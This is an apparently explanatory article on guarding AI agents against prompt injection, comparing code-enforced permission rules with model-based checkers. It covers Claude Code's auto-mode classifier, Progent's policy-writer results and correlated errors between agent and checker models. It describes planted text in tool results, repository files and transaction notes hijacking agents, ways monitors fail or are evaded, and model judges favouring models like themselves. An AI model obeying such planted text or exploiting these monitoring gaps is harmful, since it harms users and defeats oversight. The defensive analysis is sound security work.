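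Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no safeguards. That is two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

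The same test gives better evidence about a rival product, OpenAI's coding tool Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time (42 of 720) in Auto-review mode. Auto-review therefore seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current rate may differ.

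### Enforcement by code and by a model

A Cedar rule or a Gemini CLI rule gives the same decision on the same call until somebody edits it. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is not guaranteed to do so. If a user tells Claude Code not to push any changes, the classifier treats this as a reason to block, but Claude Code does not store it as a rule. The classifier has to find the instruction in the conversation at every check, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which code enforces, for anything that needs a hard guarantee. Neither of Anthropic's two articles on auto mode reports how often the classifier gives different verdicts on identical input.

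Code is also faster and far cheaper per call. Each classifier check sends part of the conversation to a model and waits for the reply. Anthropic limits the expense by leaving routine reads and edits to code and by reusing some decisions about network addresses. Since August, it has not charged individual and team subscribers for the classifier in Claude Code, but customers who pay by the token still pay for it. In ToolFence's tests, tasks took about twice as long when a model judged every call as when code handled most of them.

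Using a language model is worth the extra expense when the text of a call does not reveal its effect. If an agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the second command contains little more than a file name for a pattern to match. In its prompt, Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge the program's contents. In an incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch. A coded rule could also have blocked that role, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand.

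An attacker's text can reach the classifier even with tool results removed, because a hijacked agent can copy that text into a command or file that the classifier has to read. The classifier also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions that can come with a stranger's repository. With a Cedar rule, an attacker can choose arguments that satisfy the conditions but can't use those arguments to change them. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so it may share weaknesses with the Claude model it supervises.

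### When a checker fails

Code that enforces policies can fail without anyone noticing. Gemini CLI ignores every policy in the standard folder for administrators' policies unless the folder is protected from changes by ordinary users, as Google requires. This stops an intruder from adding permissive rules, but it also discards the administrator's own prohibitions. An underscore in an MCP server's name can also make the program misread where the name ends, and a rule for that server may then silently stop applying.

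Langflow passes tools through unguarded if a developer switches the component off, and its documentation does not cover what happens if generated guard code crashes. AgentCore handles a missing rule more safely because Cedar denies any call that no rule permits.

A model judge can fail in more ways because it depends on a remote service and has to return a readable answer. Anthropic's *Error reference* and its guide to permission modes describe these outcomes for Claude Code:

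| Failure | Result |
|---|---|
| The classifier's model is overloaded | The action does not run, and the agent can try again |
| The classifier's reply is unreadable | Claude Code blocks the action |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier | The user decides; if nobody is present, the run ends |
| The classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total | The user decides; if nobody is present, the action does not run and the agent continues |
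| An API safety check refuses the review of a subagent's finished work | The main agent receives the work with a warning that it is unreviewed |

Claude Code fails closed for individual actions, meaning that an action does not run without approval. The protection is weaker when a second agent, called a subagent, handles part of a task. The main agent still receives the subagent's output, even though the subagent may have read planted text.

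Anthropic has also relaxed its response to repeated blocks. When auto mode launched, an unattended run ended once it reached either limit. According to later documentation in Anthropic's guide, the agent keeps working. This lets an agent finish its task after a few false alarms, but it also gives a hijacked agent more chances to propose an action that the classifier will wrongly approve.

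## When one model family runs the agent and the checks

Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model that supervises another Claude model. In Sapien's tests, each model wrote the policies for its own runs, and Progent's main results use GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer. Models in a family come from one developer and share much of their training data, methods or weights, so they may also share weaknesses. If the check tends to miss the same attacks that succeed against the agent, it stops fewer of them than its own error rate suggests.

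### Misread requests and misleading data

An attacker cannot reach a policy generator that reads only the request and other trusted input, but the generator can still make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose it is Friday, and a user asks for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week". Dana Lee sent 40 pounds on Monday of the previous week, and Ben Okafor sent the same amount this Tuesday. The user means Dana. If the agent and the generator both take "last week" to mean the past seven days, the agent proposes a payment to Ben and the policy permits it. The wrong person gets the money, even though the enforcer applied the policy correctly and no attacker was involved.

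Both models may also overlook the same danger. An agent that does not recognise a transaction note as a stranger's text may obey an instruction in it. A generator that overlooks the same danger may write a policy that allows payments to any recipient. An attacker then benefits from the generator's mistake without contacting the generator.

A checker that reads untrusted data is more directly exposed, because the text that hijacks the agent may mislead the checker too. This can happen when Progent's policy writer updates a policy from a tool result, or when Sapien's judge compares an email with the notes it summarises. But even two copies of one model can respond differently to the same text, because the agent is trying to complete a task while the checker is deciding whether something is permitted.

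### The arithmetic of shared failure

Let *p* be the probability that an attack hijacks the agent, and *q* the probability that the checker would allow the attacker's call. Both fail with probability

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *r* is the correlation between their failures. If *r* is zero, the agent's failure reveals nothing about whether the checker will fail. If *r* is positive, their failures tend to fall on the same attacks.

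The following numbers are illustrative. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, the square root is about 0.137, which gives these results:

| Correlation *r* | Both fail | Checker's failure rate on attacks that hijack the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 33% |

If the agent had no resistance, only the checker would stop attacks, and 10% would succeed. At *r* = 0.5, 9.9% succeed, so the agent's own resistance adds almost nothing. This is close to the worst case, because the correlation cannot exceed about 0.51 with these values. Any higher, and the attacks on which both models fail would outnumber those the checker misses, which is impossible.

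A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice if its mistakes differ from the agent's. With an independent checker that fails on 20% of attacks, 6.0% of attacks would get through both the agent and the checker, slightly fewer than with the original checker at *r* = 0.25. If the original correlation were only 0.1, switching to the independent checker would raise the rate from 4.4% to 6.0%.

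A researcher cannot estimate *r* from a system's overall attack success rate alone. They have to record how the agent responds to each attack without a checker, then run the checker on the attacker's call in every case, including those where the agent resisted. The analytical defence rate that Tiffany and colleagues report for Sapien does not depend on *r*, because they assume a fully hijacked agent, which sets *p* to 1 and reduces the formula to *q*.

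### Progent's model comparisons from 2025

Shi and colleagues tested six policy writers in 2025 while keeping GPT-4o as the agent. Each wrote policies for AgentDojo with and without updates during the task. The figures combine the benchmark's four settings, and utility is for tasks without attacks:

| Policy writer | Utility, no updates | Utility, with updates | Attack success, no updates | Attack success, with updates |
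|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 76.3% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.1% | 76.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 63.9% | 63.9% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 62.9% | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.8% | 64.9% | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% | 64.9% | 2.1% | 19.4% |

Without updates, the policy writer read no tool results, and attack success rates were similar across all six models. The weaker models' policies let through slightly fewer attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks under them. ActGov also compared policy writers and found a similar pattern, with weaker models writing stricter rules.

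Policy updates based on tool results improved both security and utility with the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but raised attack success with the other four. Updates from Llama 3.3 let the agent complete three more of the 97 tasks, but successful attacks rose from 13 to 122 out of 629. On this benchmark, reading untrusted text weakened security much more than misreading the request did.

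The same planted texts hijacked an undefended GPT-4o agent in 41.2% of cases but rarely misled GPT-4o into writing a policy that allowed the attack. This is perhaps partly because these attacks targeted the agent, since the best attack on the policy writer misled it more often.

These results do not show that a checker should come from the agent's own family. With updates, the three policy writers developed by OpenAI averaged an attack success rate of 5.7%, compared with 12.0% for the other three. But the models also differ in capability and in their training against prompt injection, and the two weakest results came from open models, so the averages are weak evidence about the effect of family. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the closest match to GPT-4o in capability, differed from it by only four successful attacks.

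Shi and colleagues also tested different agents while GPT-4o wrote the policies:

| Agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with Progent | Number of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 2.2% | 259 → 14 |
| o3-mini | 34.2% | 3.5% | 215 → 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.2% | 1.0% | 45 → 6 |

Progent removed 95% of successful attacks on the GPT-4o agent, compared with 90% for o3-mini and 87% for Claude. If sharing a model were the main cause of joint failure, the GPT-4o agent should have benefited least. Claude's figure may be lowest because the few attacks able to hijack it closely resemble the user's task, which would also make them hard for any policy to exclude. Even two models with nothing in common can fail on the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Only six attacks on Claude still succeeded under Progent, too few to confirm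 or rule out this explanation.

Each change of agent also changed both capability and family. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to take checkers of similar ability from several families and pair each with agents from every family. It would run the same attacks on every pair and record each model's failures separately.

All these models are now old, and the rates do not describe current ones. The 2026 revision of Progent used somewhat newer models and left out two of the original attacker goals. Attack success stayed below 5% with every policy writer tested. With GPT-4o writing the policies, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% for a Claude Sonnet 4 agent, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model built to resist prompt injection. Both agents already resisted most attacks without the policies, which stopped about nine in ten of the rest.

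### Shared errors on test questions

Larger studies of shared errors use exam questions, which make it easy to compare many models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It covered 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 71 from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Hugging Face, the average agreement was 42.3%, compared with the 12.7% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, it was 60%, compared with 33%.

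Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how different features of a pair affect its agreement:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not recorded |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

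Models from the same developer make more similar errors, but models from different developers also share many errors. On Helm, high accuracy matters about six times as much to this agreement as having the same developer. Company names can also be a poor guide to how similar two models' errors are. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

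Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, is

κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp).

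To calculate the observed agreement, *c*obs, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products for each question, and average the sums over all questions. The expected agreement, *c*exp, is the agreement between two hypothetical independent models that match the real models' average probabilities of a correct answer and spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the real models are no more alike than these independent models, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes.

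For example, two models that each assign an average probability of 0.5 to the right answer on ten-option questions would agree 27.8% of the time if they were independent. If they instead agree 50% of the time, κ is (0.500 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278), or about 0.31.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study nine model judges, which marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

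They also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. A developer who replaces a weak checker with a strong one from another company may therefore get fewer checker errors, but a larger share of those errors may coincide with the agent's.

### From exam answers to permission decisions

Kim and colleagues' measure does not directly suit a decision with two outcomes. Two models that both choose the wrong outcome must have given the same answer, so every pair would score 100%. For permissions, it matters whether the models make errors on the same tool calls.

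CAPA can measure this. If each model gives one definite answer to a yes-or-no question, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency, *k*, which compares how often two models are right or wrong together with what chance would produce. The probability that both fail is then

*pq* + *k*(*p* + *q* − 2*pq*) / 2.

With the earlier values of *p* and *q*, a *k* of 0.4 gives 9.8%, almost the same result as a correlation of 0.5. A developer could therefore estimate *k* from a set of test attacks and calculate how much protection the agent and the checker provide together.

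Kim and colleagues also tested a task that is closer to a permission decision. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and people rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. It was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so an unusual rating makes both appear wrong in the same direction, which can inflate the correlation.

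Neither study included an attacker. Their results are relevant to a generator that misreads a request, because understanding a request takes similar abilities to understanding a question. They are weaker evidence about text planted by an attacker, who can search for wording that works on a particular model. Resistance to such text also depends partly on special training.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a large public competition. Attacks succeeded much less often on the Claude and GPT families than on other families. The success rate correlated only weakly with a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (−0.31, *p* = 0.3, not statistically significant). A model's family and training recipe predicted its resistance better than its general capability did.

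If an agent comes from a vulnerable family, a checker from that family is therefore likely to be vulnerable too, though not necessarily to the same attacks. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) examined attacks that make small monitoring models refuse legitimate requests. It found that joint failures correlated only weakly with a shared family (0.171) and that resistance did not follow model size. The results may differ for attacks that make a monitor approve a harmful call, which matter more for security.

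Together, the 2026 results suggest that a model's family may affect how often it fails more than whether its failures coincide with those of another model in the family. In the formula, a family that fails more often would have higher *p* and *q*, but not necessarily a high *r*. A checker from another family would then help mainly if that family resists injection well, and the difference in developer would matter less.

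### A second Gemini call as a filter

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for developers who build on Gemini, recommends a check of this kind called "Gemini as a Filter". The application makes a second call to a fast, cheap model such as Gemini Flash or Flash-Lite. This model checks input from a user or tool, or the output of the main Gemini model, against the developer's instructions on what counts as safe. The instructions can cover harmful content, damage to a company's brand, and agents that act against their intended purpose.

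The filter covers more than a permission policy does but checks less about each action. In the refund example, it might detect a suspicious instruction in a transaction note. To catch a payment to Ben that should have gone to Dana, it would also need the user's request and the transaction history, and have to interpret "last week" correctly.

The guide lists extra cost and latency as drawbacks, along with a "chance of extremely rare false negatives", but gives no error rate. It warns that motivated attackers may still get past Gemini's default safety measures and a developer's system instructions, yet the filter is also a Gemini model following instructions, and it reads the attacker's text when it checks a tool result. Its narrower task and lack of tools may make it harder to mislead, but a developer cannot know how much harder without measurements. The suggestion to use a small model adds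 to the uncertainty, since GPT-4o mini was misled more often than GPT-4o in Progent's tests.

Google Cloud also offers content filters that it describes as independent of the model and therefore robust against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. These filters cover only preset categories such as hate speech and check only responses, so they cannot determine whether a payment is authorised. For applications where malicious use is expected, the guide recommends combining the content filters with system instructions, a service that removes sensitive data, and the Gemini filter. A separate paid service, Model Armor, screens for prompt injection. A developer who gives a Gemini agent access to money would still need a rule on the payment itself.

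### What each remedy costs

The most obvious remedy is to choose a checker from another model family, but there is limited evidence that this helps. Using models from different companies reduces the overlap in their wrong answers by a few percentage points, but the models are still far from independent. The developer also has to send the user's data to a second company and test the system again whenever either company changes its model. These drawbacks are small for a generator that reads only the request, because it runs once per task and sees little private data. A judge may have to read emails or bank records, which makes a second provider harder to justify.

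If the only practical alternative to a checker from the agent's own model family is a weaker model, that model may block legitimate work. Kim and colleagues found that judges undervalue models more accurate than themselves, because they mark correct answers wrong when their own answers differ. A weak checker could block an agent's correct tool call for the same reason.

A checker with a lower failure rate is a safer improvement when nobody has measured the correlation. Joint failures can't be more frequent than the checker's own failures, so reducing *q* from 10% to 5% limits them to 5% even in the worst case. But the competition results suggest that a high score on general tests is a poor guide to injection resistance, so the developer needs to test the checker against injection in its actual role, including attacks aimed at the checker itself. A stronger model usually costs more and may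 take longer, which matters most when it judges every call. Using it only to write the initial policy, or to make the few decisions that require untrusted data, keeps the extra expense down.

Using code to enforce a policy removes the model from that step. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of applying the same policy to tool calls: formal logic rules, ordinary code with handwritten checks, and a language model. All three received the same structured facts about the tools and the task. Each decided all 20 test scenarios correctly, including some that involved combinations of calls, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside service.

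The model was therefore no less accurate than the logic rules, but 20 scenarios are too few to rule out a substantial error rate. A checker that was wrong 10% of the time would have about a one in eight chance of a perfect score. The test also gave the model organised facts instead of raw emails or web pages, so it reveals little about how well the model resists planted text. The clearer advantage of the logic rules is that they give the same answer every time and a person can trace the reason for each decision.

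Those rules have to be complete. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations of calls and about tools whose behaviour did not match their descriptions, performance fell substantially. Code also enforces whatever policy it is given, including one based on a misreading of "last week".

Generic rules written by people can limit the damage from such mistakes. If the bank's developer requires the user's approval for any payment above 500 pounds, an error shared by the agent and the generator cannot cause a larger payment without that approval. The human-written rules that stopped every attack on Progent in Agent Security Bench did not reduce utility, which was 69.4% under attack, compared with 68.6% for the machine-written policies. But someone has to maintain the list of trusted tools those rules rely on.

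For an agent that makes payments, a payment cap and a list of trusted tools are probably a better first safeguard than a checker from another family, because their effect doesn't depend on how correlated the two models' errors are, which is unknown. But they are too blunt to replace a policy for each task. People can also make the same mistakes as a model, as Yu and colleagues found with their handwritten airline rules.
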